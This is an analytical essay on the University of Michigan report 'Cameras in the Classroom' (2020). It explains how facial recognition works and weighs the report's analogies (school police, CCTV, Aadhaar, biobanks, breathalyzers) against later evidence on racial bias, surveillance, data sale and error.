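# "Cameras in the Classroom": the University of Michigan report on facial recognition in schools

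## What is the report, and how does it predict the effects of a technology few schools had used?

*Cameras in the Classroom* (2020), by Claire Galligan, Hannah Rosenfeld, Molly Kleinman and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, is a study of how facial recognition would affect schools and the people in them. Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with stored faces to identify a person or confirm an identity. Few schools had it at the time, so the researchers predicted its effects from what had happened in eleven older cases, including security cameras, breathalyzers and police officers in schools. They called for a ban based on those cases.

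The report came out on 10 August 2020. It was the first from the Technology Assessment Project (TAP), which Michigan's Science, Technology, and Public Policy program (STPP) had launched in the autumn of 2019. Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, directed both. Kleinman managed the program and had a doctorate in higher education policy. Galligan had just finished her bachelor's degree, and Rosenfeld was a master's student who had worked in the technology industry for more than seven years. In a University of Michigan webinar that September, also titled *Cameras in the Classroom* (2020), Parthasarathy credited Galligan and Rosenfeld with much of the case research and writing.

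The team chose schools because facial recognition was not yet widespread there and because pupils are particularly vulnerable (p. 8). The first reason is partly tactical, as Rosenfeld explained in We Are Commons' essay on the method, *Predicting Technology Futures by Examining Our Past*. She wanted to reach policymakers while they were still asking whether to use the technology.

In the 2015–16 school year, 94% of American public schools locked or monitored their doors and 81% used security cameras (p. 22). After a run of school shootings, many administrators wanted more accurate and less obtrusive security. During the pandemic, most facial recognition software failed on masked faces (p. 18), yet the University of Michigan's *Study finds facial recognition technology in schools presents problems, recommends ban* (2020) listed contact tracing among its possible school uses. Common Dreams (2020)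 quoted the campaigner Evan Greer accusing surveillance vendors of exploiting the pandemic.

Two months earlier, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd and other Black Americans, Amazon had barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, Microsoft had promised not to sell face recognition to police departments until a federal law was in place, and IBM had promised to stop developing the technology (p. 22). Amazon's and Microsoft's commitments concerned police customers and did not apply to schools. Galligan and colleagues also pointed out that small start-ups, rather than these large companies, were leading the field.

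### How facial recognition works

The software first finds a face in the camera's picture, a step called detection. It then takes measurements, such as the face's length and width and the distance between the eyes, and codes them as a set of numbers called a faceprint (pp. 17–18). By 2020, many systems used neural networks that learn from example photographs what to measure, but these also produce a list of numbers. The software then compares the new faceprint with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. A pair that scores above a chosen threshold counts as a match (p. 63).

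Facial recognition can be used for identification or verification. In identification, or one-to-many matching, the system searches for one face among many stored faces, as when a school camera checks passers-by against a watchlist. In verification, or one-to-one matching, it checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner.

The system can wrongly match two different people (a false positive) or miss a true match (a false negative). Vendors often report accuracy as sensitivity, the share of true matches that the system finds, and specificity, the share of non-matches that it correctly rejects. Developers can improve both while they are building the software. After that, the customer can improve one only by moving the match threshold, which worsens the other (p. 18). A higher threshold reduces false positives, but the system then misses more of the people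 it should catch.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many comparisons the software makes. If a school has 100 faces on its watchlist and its software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, each person at the door is compared with all 100 faces and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a false alarm. With 1,000 people coming in every morning, that makes about one false alarm a day, though a dangerous visitor may never appear. The same software would seem almost flawless at unlocking a phone, because it would make only one comparison at a time.

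Schools had several uses in mind for facial recognition (p. 22). A system could look for people on a watchlist, or for anyone whose face was not in a database of pupils and staff, and refuse them entry to the building or a classroom. It could also take attendance, charge for lunch and check out library books. The type of error that does harm depends on the use. With a watchlist, it is a false positive, because a harmless visitor is treated as a suspect, but at a door that opens only for known faces, a false negative means that a pupil is treated as an intruder.

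### Analogical case comparison

"Cameras in the Classroom" anticipates the effects of a new technology by studying how earlier technologies and practices were built, used and regulated, a method it calls analogical case comparison (p. 23). The report argues that "innovations are more predictable than we think" (p. 24), rejecting the familiar excuse that policymakers cannot regulate innovation because it moves too fast and its consequences are unpredictable.

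That confidence rests on two premises. The first is that technologies reflect the social and political setting that produces them. In the competitive American health market, for example, biomedical innovation tends to favour technical novelty over usefulness to patients. The second is that past controversies show which worries, affected groups and remedies are likely to recur. For example, some people fear that police will get hold of biological samples given for research, and the same argument can be made about face data (p. 24).

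*Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) had already proposed analogical case studies as one of four strands of research, alongside mapping of research programs, communication and early warning, and technology assessment and choice. TAP based its forecast almost entirely on the case studies.

The team looked for two kinds of analogue (p. 25). Some resemble facial recognition in function, such as closed-circuit television (CCTV), a network of security cameras feeding a set of monitors or recorders. Others resemble it in their moral and social implications, such as biobanks, which store biological samples and raise questions about consent and ownership. The team counted people and rules as technologies, as well as machines, so the list includes school resource officers (police officers stationed in US schools) alongside metal detectors.

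The researchers built their list of cases in rounds. They first read scholarly literature and some primary sources on the obvious candidates, which led them to others, such as the breathalyzer, with its history of disputed accuracy. They then developed full histories and looked into effects they had not considered at the start, such as how officers and metal detectors meant to keep schools safe often made racism worse (p. 25). Parthasarathy said in the University of Michigan webinar that they ended up with eleven cases, and that by then five main conclusions were clear.

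The first prediction, exacerbating racism, is that cameras will single out Black and brown pupils and misidentify them more often. The second, normalizing surveillance, is that children will get used to being watched constantly. Mission creep, in which a system spreads from its stated purpose to uses nobody approved, will add to this. The third, defining the "acceptable student", is that schools will see more and so punish more, including harmless departures from social norms such as a style of dress. The fourth, commodifying data, is that a market will develop in data about pupils' faces and movements. The fifth, institutionalizing inaccuracy, is that errors will persist in a system that looks objective but depends on human judgment throughout.

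The table follows the authors' own overview of which case supports which prediction (pp. 26–29). Their later chapters sometimes use a case more widely.

| Case | What it is | Implication it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar | India's national biometric identity system | Normalizing surveillance; defining the "acceptable student" |
| Airport security | Bag searches, body scanners and the agents who run them | Exacerbating racism |
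| Biobanks | Stores of biological samples for research | Commodifying data |
| Breathalyzers | Devices that estimate blood alcohol from breath | Institutionalizing inaccuracy |
| School CCTV | Camera networks, especially in British schools | Normalizing surveillance; defining the "acceptable student"; institutionalizing inaccuracy |
| Fingerprinting | Prints taken for police work and for school services | Normalizing surveillance; institutionalizing inaccuracy |
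| Metal detectors | Weapons screening in schools | Exacerbating racism |
| *Moore v. Regents* | California ruling of 1990 that a patient did not own his discarded cells | Commodifying data |
| Predictive policing | Software that forecasts where crime will occur | Defining the "acceptable student"; commodifying data; institutionalizing inaccuracy |
| School resource officers | Police officers stationed in schools | Exacerbating racism |
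| Stop and frisk | Police power to stop and question people who seem suspicious | Exacerbating racism |

### Do the cases support a prediction?

The weakest part of the method is how it selects cases. The study included biobanks because they raise concerns about consent and ownership, so their consent problems are not independent evidence that facial recognition will have the same ones. A case like this can show how data collected for one purpose ends up serving another, who profits, and what a court does when somebody objects, but not how often technologies of this general type go wrong, because the ones that went right had little chance of being picked. Yet Galligan and colleagues make a claim about frequency when they write that facial recognition "will likely have" all five implications (p. 8).

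"Cameras in the Classroom" attributes a fault to each of its eleven cases (pp. 26–27). None is a technology that schools adopted without much trouble. The report has no case study of locked and monitored doors, which nearly all public schools had and which control entry, the purpose of much school facial recognition. It also has none of phones that unlock by face, which use the same technology and which it describes as readily accepted by buyers (p. 21). Both may be poor analogues, since a locked door gathers no data and a phone's owner can choose a passcode instead, but the report should explain why it left them out. It does include fingerprint payment in school canteens, and repeats supporters' claims of shorter queues, less theft and less stigma for children on free meals (p. 39) without testing them.

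There is also no rule for deciding when an analogy has failed. In her We Are Commons essay, Rosenfeld recommends breaking each technology into its elements, comparing them, and adding other cases when one overlaps at only one or two points. This is sensible advice, but it does not settle how much difference is too much. In practice, the authors tend to treat differences as reasons to expect more harm. Facial recognition can do more than CCTV, so they expect its psychological effects to be worse (p. 42). They expect harm from inaccurate software, and suggest that perfectly accurate software might do even more (p. 12). Both could be true, since misidentifying children and tracking them flawlessly harm them in different ways. Still, it is hard to see what finding about accuracy would have counted in the technology's favour.

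Rosenfeld defends the method on the grounds that the team collected overlapping cases, so other researchers would probably have reached the same conclusions from different ones. A second team working from its own list could check this, but she reports no such trial, and there are reasons to doubt that it would be a fair test. The team considered only technologies that appeared in the academic literature, where a controversial system is presumably easier to find than a dull one, and a search that ends once the pattern looks clear is unlikely to find a case that contradicts it. The overlap is also uneven, since the report's overview uses the four cases behind the prediction about racism to support no other prediction. None of the four is a matching technology, and in all of them people decide whom or where to search. The prediction could still hold, because people will also decide where the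 cameras go and what to do about an alert, but the argument for it is much more about institutions than about software.

Other writers on anticipating technology are less sure that prediction is possible. Selin (2014) writes in *Negotiating Plausibility*, "We simply cannot predict the outcomes of technological change with any accuracy." The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe prediction as arguably the hardest task in assessing a technology's ethical, legal and societal issues. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, discusses the historian Jill Lepore's review of forecasts made in 1968 for the year 2018. Lepore found that most of the expected machines had arrived, but that most of them had consequences wildly different from those anticipated. TAP has a fair answer to Lepore's finding,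 because it was forecasting how schools, police and vendors behave when given a surveillance tool, and that behavior may well change less than technology does.

### The authors' answers

Galligan and colleagues write that people tend to overestimate a new technology's benefits and play down its harms (p. 85), and Rosenfeld adds that companies' optimistic stories can take hold long before the product is common. This is a good reason to look for harms, but it gives much less support to the verdict that the benefits are unlikely to outweigh the risks, because a general habit of overselling doesn't show how large the actual benefits are. "Cameras in the Classroom" makes a more specific point about the largest promised benefit, preventing school shootings. Shootings are so rare that nobody could easily tell whether cameras had prevented any (p. 64). Vendors therefore cannot show that the product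 works, but the same lack of evidence means critics cannot readily show that it fails.

The report's other answer is that waiting is risky, because schools that have paid for a system will probably keep it whether or not it works (p. 84). Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that legislators often want evidence of harm before they act, and by the time that evidence exists the cameras are already installed. Even Selin, who has doubts about prediction, rejects waiting because early choices close off better ones. This is the stronger reply because it does not need an accurate forecast. If removing a system is much harder than delaying it, a moderate chance of serious harm is reason enough to act early. It leaves open whether acting early should mean a permanent ban, a moratorium (a temporary halt) or a small trial with a fixed end.

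TAP has kept using the method. Parthasarathy, Djokic and colleagues (2024), introducing a conference panel on it, listed further work on vaccine hesitancy, large language models and advanced nuclear reactors. They described rounds of case-finding that by then included brainstorming and speculative fiction. Rosenfeld had said that the method could reveal unexpected benefits as well as harms. The University of Michigan's *What's in the Chatterbox?* (2022), the project's report on language models, does name some, such as wider access to legal and medical expertise, but calls them unlikely if a narrow group builds the models without proper assessment and oversight. The University of Michigan's *New language-learning algorithms risk reinforcing inequalities, social fragmentation, per U-M study* advertised the method with another analogue picked for its fault, the spirometer, a lung-function device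 with a false assumption about race built into it.

In *Using historical cases to shape public and policy discussion about emerging technologies*, Parthasarathy (2024) acknowledged that the "meta-analysis" and the lack of quantitative data had puzzled some readers. She also wrote that the project had accurately predicted many of the impacts of the technologies it studied. Her abstract gives no count of correct and incorrect predictions, so the claim is hard to assess.

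## Why did the authors expect more racism and constant surveillance, and do those analogies hold?

Galligan and colleagues expect facial recognition to worsen racism in schools even where the software works. Administrators decide where the cameras go, officers confirm the matches, and people decide what counts as misbehaviour (p. 37). If they watch Black and brown pupils more closely than white ones, the system will flag more of them, and the school can present the result as fair because an algorithm produced it (p. 34). Higher error rates on darker faces would make this worse, but the argument can hold without them, provided that older security measures really worked this way and that a camera with matching software is enough like them.

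### School police

Of the report's analogies, later research has best tested the one with school resource officers. These officers first appeared in the 1940s, as American schools began to integrate. The early adopters served large numbers of Black and Latinx pupils or were admitting them to mostly white schools for the first time (p. 32). By the time of the report, 51% of high schools with majority Black or Latinx enrolment had an officer, compared with 42% of high schools overall, and Black pupils faced detention or arrest at school at more than twice the rate of their white classmates (p. 33). The authors infer that schools will also install facial recognition in the name of safety, and that Black and brown pupils will again receive most of the punishment.

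These figures don't show that officers caused the difference in arrests, because a school with a lot of trouble may be more likely to ask for an officer. Sorensen, Avila-Acosta and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *The Thin Blue Line in Schools*. The US Department of Justice scores police agencies that apply for grants to hire school officers, and funds those above a cutoff. Of 791 eligible applicants, 104 won grants between 2015 and 2017. Schools served by agencies just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, except that the first group is more likely to gain an officer, so comparing them (a regression discontinuity design) comes close to an experiment.

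An additional full-time officer raised out-of-school suspensions by 1.4 to 3.0 pupils per 100, or 35% to 80% of the average rate. The increase among Black pupils was 5.2 per 100, nearly double the increase among white pupils. Expulsions rose by 0.56 per 100 Black pupils and 0.17 per 100 white pupils, and police referrals and arrests also rose more than twice as much for Black pupils. Some of these racial differences are not statistically significant, because few schools had enough pupils from each group for a precise estimate, but every estimated increase was larger for Black pupils. This is much better evidence than the report had for the claim that police in schools widen racial gaps in punishment.

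The same study also found that having an officer in a school reduced fights, threats and other violence without guns by about 30%, although this effect disappeared in some versions of the statistical model. Reported gun offences rose by more than 150%, probably because officers found more guns. Galligan and colleagues mention safety only as the officers' stated purpose (p. 32), so their readers wouldn't learn that there might be a trade-off.

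Their account of where officers work is also out of date. They write that most American schools have none (p. 33), but by 2021–22 about 61% of public schools had one at least once a week, according to Advancement Project's *Policing Black Youth* (2026). Sorensen and Avila-Acosta observed in *Navigating the tradeoffs of police in schools* (2023) that many districts that removed their officers in 2020 had brought them back. In the sample that Sorensen and colleagues studied, schools with officers had a higher share of white pupils than schools without them, the reverse of what the 51% and 42% figures suggest. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the newer sample includes elementary schools and covers only places whose police had applied for a grant, and its officers were most common in towns and rural areas. Still, evidence on how officers treat pupils now supports the prediction better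 than evidence on where schools place them.

Sorensen and colleagues cite a survey in which officers at schools with more Black pupils were more involved in discipline, while those at schools with more white pupils focused on outside threats. Schools could easily differ in the same way in how they use cameras, with some schools using them to look for strangers and others to watch their own pupils.

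It is harder to say how much of an officer's effect a camera would reproduce. Officers can't suspend anyone, but Sorensen and colleagues describe two ways they can still raise suspensions. An officer may notice more misconduct and report it to the principal, or may threaten an arrest unless the principal acts. A camera can help staff notice misconduct but can't threaten an arrest, and the study does not measure how much each of the two contributes to suspensions. How much misconduct a camera reveals also depends on how the school uses the system. Software that compares adults at the front door with a list of banned visitors won't detect two pupils fighting in a corridor, whereas software that lets staff search a week of recordings for one pupil's face could uncover a great deal.

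### Stop and frisk, airports and metal detectors

Stop and frisk allows police to stop and search people on reasonable suspicion of a crime, without the probable cause that an arrest requires. In 1999 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, reported that Black and Latinx people made up 49.3% of New York City's population but 83.6% of police stops, while white people made up 43.4% of the population and 12.9% of stops (p. 33). Per head, police stopped Black and Latinx New Yorkers five to six times as often as white New Yorkers. These figures alone don't establish bias, since police may make more stops where there is more crime. But Galligan and colleagues cite a 2007 analysis by Andrew Gelman and colleagues, which found that the gap remained after accounting for crime rates. It also found that stops of minority residents led to arrest less often than stops of white residents, suggesting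 that officers needed less reason to stop them (pp. 33–34).

The parallel with facial recognition is loose, because a police officer picks out one person in the street, whereas a camera at a school door scans everyone. But staff still use discretion when they draw up the watchlist and respond to alerts. Suppose a school puts every suspended pupil on its watchlist, and suspends Black pupils at twice the rate of white pupils. Black pupils will then be twice as likely to set off an alert even if the software never makes a mistake, and staff can truthfully say that the software flagged them.

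Stop and frisk supports only the part of this argument about discretion. The report relies on predictive policing for the idea that an algorithm gives a biased result more authority, since police departments have defended arrests in court as unbiased because software guided them (pp. 61–62). Testing the whole argument would require records, by race, of whom schools put on watchlists and what staff did after each alert. Until someone collects those records, stop and frisk is only a plausible parallel.

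Airport screening is closer to a door camera, because everyone goes through it and agents then choose some people for a closer look. In survey data from Lum and colleagues (2015), non-white travellers were more likely than white ones to face additional screening, and reported more embarrassment (p. 34). Bias could enter when agents make that choice, even though everyone is scanned first, but a survey of travellers can't show why agents chose them.

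Metal detectors also scan everyone, so much of the racial difference comes from which schools have them. Among high-violence schools, those with mostly minority pupils are significantly more likely to use them (p. 36). Pupils who pass through them feel less safe, even after researchers control for the level of violence at the school. Education Week (2021) describes a similar pattern for highly visible surveillance in general, but it may not apply to software that runs unseen on a school's existing cameras.

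Visible security doesn't always have this effect, either. Sorensen and colleagues cite research in which school police generally made pupils, staff and parents feel safer. In another study, however, officers made no difference overall, and Black pupils felt less safe.

In *Infrastructure of social control*, Johnson and Jabbari studied surveillance measures as a group, using a national survey of high school pupils that began in 2002. After controlling for disorder and misbehaviour, they found that schools with high surveillance were more likely to suspend pupils than schools with low surveillance. According to Johnson's slides for the National Academies, pupils at high-surveillance schools also scored 1.51 points lower in twelfth-grade mathematics and had about 18% lower odds of attending college. The losses extended to pupils the school had never suspended, according to WashU's *Tighter Security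 Leads to Lower Test Scores, Study Finds*, and Black pupils were four times as likely to attend a high-surveillance school. The racial harm comes largely from this greater exposure to surveillance, as it does with metal detectors.

Evidence of this kind, which links surveillance to what pupils learn, would have strengthened the report. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence on school police, because statistical controls can't remove differences between schools that the survey didn't record. The package also includes security sweeps and metal detectors, so the effect of cameras alone can't be separated out.

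### Cameras in British schools

The next two predictions are that pupils will get used to constant surveillance and that schools will punish them for harmless differences. Both are based on the use of CCTV in Britain, where about 85% of secondary schools had it (p. 44), and above all on the criminologist Emmeline Taylor's interviews with pupils. Schools installed the cameras for security and then used them to catch truants, bullies and smokers (p. 39). Galligan and colleagues call this mission creep and expect it to happen with facial recognition too. Bullying is arguably a security matter, but it is hard to say the same of truancy or smoking.

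Pupils also told Taylor that the staff watching the screens judged people by appearance, and that "certain styles of dress had become shorthand for deviancy", especially hooded tops (p. 44). Judging people by appearance is central to the "acceptable student" argument.

Interviews like these are good evidence that pupils experienced the cameras as unfair, but they can't show how often pupils were treated unfairly. That would take a comparison of punishments for pupils who behaved alike and dressed differently. The technology also differs, since facial recognition compares faces rather than clothes, but it can supply a pupil's name. Without it, staff who see an unfamiliar pupil in a hooded top on a recording have to find out who it is, and in a large school that may be too much trouble for a minor offence. Matching software can identify the pupil in seconds. The analogy therefore holds best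 for systems that staff can search after the event, and poorly for a watchlist of outsiders.

Research on school police has given some support to the wider claim that surveillance falls hardest on pupils who differ from the norm. Galligan and colleagues reported that officers were two to four times more likely to refer disabled pupils to law enforcement than non-disabled pupils (p. 44). Sorensen and colleagues estimate that an additional officer leads to 0.50 more referrals or arrests per 100 pupils with disabilities and 0.18 more per 100 pupils without.

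Taylor's interviewees resented the cameras but felt they could do nothing about them (p. 41). Birnhack and colleagues (2017) found in interviews that pupils accepted cameras where there was a strong reason, such as security, but not for monitoring behaviour (p. 39). In the focus groups on pandemic contact tracing in *Views and Needs of Students, Parents, and Teachers on Closed-Circuit Television*, pupils similarly wanted the school to keep the data and use it only for its stated purpose. Some parents had not known that their schools already had cameras.

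The interviews support the prediction that pupils will feel powerless, but none of this evidence quite establishes that surveillance becomes normal to children who grow up with it. That prediction remains untested. Pupils who are resigned to surveillance look the same from outside as pupils who accept it, so testing whether surveillance lowers their expectations of privacy would require following them into adulthood and comparing them with pupils from schools without cameras.

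Galligan and colleagues also argue that schools would give up privacy for very little, because CCTV "rarely deters crime" (p. 67). They cite an analysis for the British Home Office by Gill and colleagues (2005), in which only 2 of 14 schemes significantly reduced crime, both of them in car parks, and the crime merely moved elsewhere (p. 67). *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, a 2019 review of forty years of research by Piza, Welsh and colleagues, found a modest but significant fall in crime, which was largest in car parks but also occurred in residential areas. A 2020 review by the same four researchers covered 76 studies, all of which measured crime before and after in areas with and without cameras, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. The 2019 review was available to Galligan and colleagues and makes their claim about deterrence too strong, although the evidence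 organisation 3ie gives that review a "low" confidence rating.

Cameras may work less well in schools than in car parks. Biometric Update's *US schools left on their own to figure out biometric surveillance policies* describes a study that followed a nationally representative sample of 850 American school districts and found no difference in crime between schools with and without security cameras. At best, the cameras reduced property crime. Galligan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from Taylor's work on British schools, where CCTV did not meaningfully reduce crime and often just moved it out of the cameras' view (pp. 38–39). So the report's pessimism about cameras holds up reasonably well for schools.

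Piza and colleagues also found that cameras reduced crime more where somebody actively monitored them, and Galligan and colleagues blame the failure of school CCTV on the lack of constant monitoring (pp. 38–39). Vendors sell matching software to provide that monitoring. The poor record of unwatched cameras is therefore weak evidence of how well facial recognition would work against a known person on a watchlist, though the software would still do nothing about a pupil who wasn't on the list.

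### Fingerprints and Aadhaar

In the 1980s many schools fingerprinted children in the hope of finding them if they went missing. Decades later, British secondary schools had taken the prints of more than a million pupils, who used them to pay for lunch, open doors and borrow books (p. 39). Galligan and colleagues present these as one practice that spread and became normal. The history shows that schools grew comfortable with fingerprinting, but it is a poor example of mission creep, because schools bought the canteen scanners separately and did not reuse the old prints. The report's summary also states that fingerprinting makes people feel powerless (p. 10), but the chapter cites only the fears of parents and critics (pp. 40–41).

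The prediction that schools would use facial recognition in lunch queues, as they had used fingerprints, was right. In 2021 North Ayrshire Council in Scotland used facial recognition for payment in nine school canteens, affecting 2,569 pupils, according to *Facial recognition technology in schools*, a page by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator.

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, ties a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, irises and face. It had enrolled about 1.2 billion people, who needed it for welfare, pensions and mobile phones (p. 40). In 2017 some 210 government websites leaked names, addresses, bank details and identity numbers, and reporters bought access to people's contact details for the equivalent of eight dollars (pp. 54–55). Galligan and colleagues ask how a school district could protect such data if the Indian government could not, and point out that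 people can't replace a fingerprint as they can a password. The question is fair, but neither leak, as they describe it, included fingerprints or iris scans, so the two leaks are better evidence of careless record-keeping than of a permanent loss. The report refers only in passing to other breaches that exposed biometric data.

Aadhaar also excludes people. Manual labourers and leprosy patients may have fingerprints that scanners can't read, and in the state of Jharkhand the system left 20% of households without their food rations, over five times the previous rate (p. 45). Galligan and colleagues expect facial recognition to similarly leave some pupils unable to buy lunch or register their attendance.

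*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the Jharkhand reforms using randomized and natural experiments. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. This confirms large-scale exclusion but not the 20% figure, which is a share of households rather than a count of people.

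Researchers disagree about the benefit. Checking identities did little against corruption until the government combined it with "reconciliation", which cut a ration shop's new grain supplies by the amount that electronic records suggested it still had. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, call the experimenters' summary misleading and argue that, despite this short-lived episode, the system brought pain without gain. Muralidharan and colleagues replied that their critics accept most of the findings, and defended their method. Some of the harm came from decisions about records and involved no scanner. The state cancelled ration cards it believed were fake, but close to 88% of them belonged to genuine households, according to a survey reported by The Wire.

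Biometric welfare has gone better elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Aadhaar's success story deserves a closer look* describes a randomized trial in Andhra Pradesh, covering 157 sub-districts and about 19 million people, in which biometric smartcards unconnected to Aadhaar reduced payment delays and theft. The Indian evidence supports the report's warning about any system that refuses a service until a match succeeds, but it suggests that the harm depends heavily on how officials run the system. A canteen can feed a child whose scan fails and sort out the payment later, but the evidence from Jharkhand doesn't show how many schools would.

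### Pupils who already live with facial recognition

Research on pupils in schools with facial recognition would be a better test than any of these analogies, but it remains scarce, even though there are plenty of pupils to study. In a 2023 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit, 33% of American teachers said their school or district used the technology, though some may have been thinking of ordinary cameras. In the same survey, 55% of students were worried about it (Biometric Update, *As US schools rush into facial recognition, parents and students remain concerned*).

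The most vivid account comes from Chinese journalism published before the Michigan report. Sixth Tone found that a Beijing secondary school had not told its 3,300 pupils that cameras above the blackboard were tracking them by face. Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) reports that when one boy explained this to his friends, another said he wanted to smash the camera, and a third hushed him in case it had recorded the remark. Their anger and caution resemble what Taylor heard in Britain, though a few boys in one school can't show how common either reaction is.

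Recent academic work mostly concerns other questions or older students. *Solução de reconhecimento biométrico facial como estratégia para otimizar o processo* (2025), a Brazilian study, is about saving class time by using facial recognition to take attendance. *Na Educação Inclusiva, o Viés Algorítmico* examines bias in the system used by public schools in the Brazilian state of Paraná, but relies on documents and previous research. Chinese university students surveyed for *Exploring college students' risk perception and acceptance intention of facial recognition technology* (2024) trusted the technology less when they saw risks to their privacy or psychological wellbeing, so living on a "smart campus" had not made them indifferent to those risks.

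In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), university students rated imagined classes in which software read their emotions from their faces or tracked their gaze. They expected to feel anxious and distracted, and worried that the software would flag them as struggling. Their ratings of the two methods did not differ significantly. Neither method identifies anyone, which suggests that much of the discomfort comes from being observed at all, and that a school could cause it without identifying students.

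## Why did the authors expect pupils' data to be sold and errors to persist, and do those analogies hold?

Identification matters more to the report's last two predictions, because companies can sell data that ties a face to a name, and software can match a face to the wrong name. Galligan and colleagues expect a market in pupils' data (pp. 47–55). They also expect errors to persist, because schools will trust the software without maintaining it properly (pp. 56–68).

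### Moore's cells and Vigilant's cameras

The legal part of the argument starts from *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1990 California Supreme Court case. John Moore had a rare leukaemia, and his doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, noticed that his blood was valuable for research. The doctor kept taking samples, developed a cell line from them, patented it and licensed it to companies. Moore saw no consent form until after the first patent application. The court held that the doctor had a duty to tell Moore about the research and the possible profit. It also held that Moore did not own the cells, because he had essentially discarded them (p. 51).

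The report describes this ruling in two incompatible ways. According to its list of cases, the court decided that researchers can overlook consent and notification for the sake of innovation (p. 27), but the later chapter correctly includes the duty to tell the patient. *Moore* therefore suggests that pupils could not claim a share of what a company earns from their faces, but not that the company could collect images of them in secret.

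*Moore* is also an awkward precedent for faces, because people don't discard them. The judges acknowledged earlier decisions that let people sue over the unauthorized business use of their likeness, and they gave weight to the social value of medical research. Galligan and colleagues concede that facial recognition companies have no justification that strong (p. 52). But they add that American courts have since mostly denied property rights in data to consumers who hadn't planned to use or sell it themselves, and few pupils will have planned to. Those later decisions support the prediction about ownership better than *Moore* does.

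The main evidence on whether anyone will sell the data is the case of Vigilant Solutions, a company that sold licence-plate cameras to private clients and then sold police access to the data. The database became so valuable that Vigilant gave cameras away to enlarge it. It grew to over 13 billion plate sightings, with more than 250 million added each month (pp. 48–49). Vigilant later added facial recognition, entered the education market and encouraged school security teams to share data with local police.

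This is a close analogy, since the same company was selling to schools. But it is only one company, and the report describes another, RealNetworks, whose SAFR system has no sharing platform and leaves each school to build its own database (p. 65). A vendor that never receives pupils' face data has much less to sell. The report gives no example of a company selling such data, so its statement that the data "will be sold and bought" (p. 47) is a forecast based on companies' incentives.

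The evidence that data gets reused without being sold is better. Since 2016 police have subpoenaed Google for the location data of everyone near a crime, and they served a warrant on Ancestry.com to search its DNA database (p. 50). A school could likewise install facial recognition for lunch payments and later use it to enforce the dress code, or police could ask the school when undocumented parents had visited. This can happen whenever records are stored, even if no vendor plans to profit from them. A school would therefore avoid much of the problem by deleting every scan that doesn't match its watchlist, whoever legally owns the data.

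### Consent

Biobanks, which store biological samples, offer several models of consent (pp. 52–53). Most ask for blanket consent, in which a donor agrees once to all future research and can usually withdraw later. Under dynamic consent, donors decide study by study. Some technology campaigners go further and want consent to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific to each use.

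All of these models assume that people can say no without losing something they need. Pupils mostly can't, because they have to attend school. They also may not understand how a company could use their data. The cameras scan whoever walks past, so to exempt a pupil who refuses, the software would first have to scan her face to identify her. Companies may also pool faces from many schools, which makes each face more valuable, and a group has no way to consent (p. 54).

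American law gives families little help. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act formally requires families' consent, but schools can give it on their behalf. If a school approves a product that turns out to violate pupils' privacy, their families have no individual remedy. The federal government can withhold the school's funding, but at the time of the report it had never done so (p. 53). Some states, including Illinois, had stricter rules on biometric data.

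The argument works well for security cameras but less well for services that pupils can decline. A canteen that also accepts cards gives pupils a real alternative to facial recognition, as long as the card queue moves at a reasonable speed. Galligan and colleagues pay little attention to this difference when they conclude that meaningful consent is unattainable.

### Breathalyzers

Breathalyzers are the report's main example of a device that people trust more than its upkeep justifies. The Canadian Society of Forensic Science recommends that officers have at least 20 hours of instruction, 31 hours of practical training and 3 hours of examinations before they test drivers, and at least 7 hours of refresher courses if they haven't used the device for a year. Few police departments meet these standards (p. 62). The US Food and Drug Administration does not regulate breathalyzers, so a manufacturer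 can change the design without testing it again (p. 65). Galligan and colleagues expect schools, which are often short of money and staff, to struggle in the same way.

*Cameras in the Classroom* says that judges in New York and New Jersey barred more than 30,000 breath tests in twelve months (p. 62). Its source, the New York Times article *These machines can put you in jail. Don't trust them* (2019), names Massachusetts and New Jersey. The report also says that courts let prosecutors examine the machines' software (p. 65), but defence lawyers asked for this and outside experts did the work. It says that the court in Washington state accepted the experts' findings, but those findings never reached court.

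These slips don't make the breathalyzer reliable. The New York Times found results that were up to 40% too high, and a machine in Massachusetts that officers had used with rats nesting inside. But the report blames police departments for poor maintenance, and the largest failures happened at the state level. New Jersey's top court excluded tests from 20,667 cases because of one state police officer's misconduct in calibrating the machines, according to JURIST's *New Jersey Supreme Court finds breathalyzer inadmissible in 20,000 drunk driving cases* (2018). That ruling probably accounts for most of the 30,000. In Massachusetts, the state forensic laboratory had hidden records of hundreds of failed calibrations. Galligan and colleagues want more government oversight of surveillance technology (p. 66), but here the overseers were at fault, and because oversight was centralized, their failures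 spoiled thousands of results at once.

The dispute continued after the report came out. WBUR's *mass prosecutors stop using breathalyzer tests in drunk driving cases* (2021) reports that many Massachusetts district attorneys suspended their use of the tests, while the state insisted that the tests were reliable and that only 38 of its 8,000 operators lacked proper certification.

Face-matching software doesn't use chemical solutions that can go stale, but schools can neglect it in other ways, such as by keeping old photographs or an old version of the program. Pinellas County in Florida was still using a 2014 version in 2020 (p. 63). *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, whereas two from 2024 and 2025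 matched them easily. A school that never updates its system will miss improvements of this size.

Breathalyzer errors came to light because defendants had lawyers with a reason to look for them. A visitor whom the software wrongly flags at the door can often show who she is within a minute, while a driver can't disprove a blood alcohol reading that quickly. A pupil whom the software misidentifies in last week's recording is worse off than the visitor, because she may have no easy way to prove where she was and nobody to examine the software for her.

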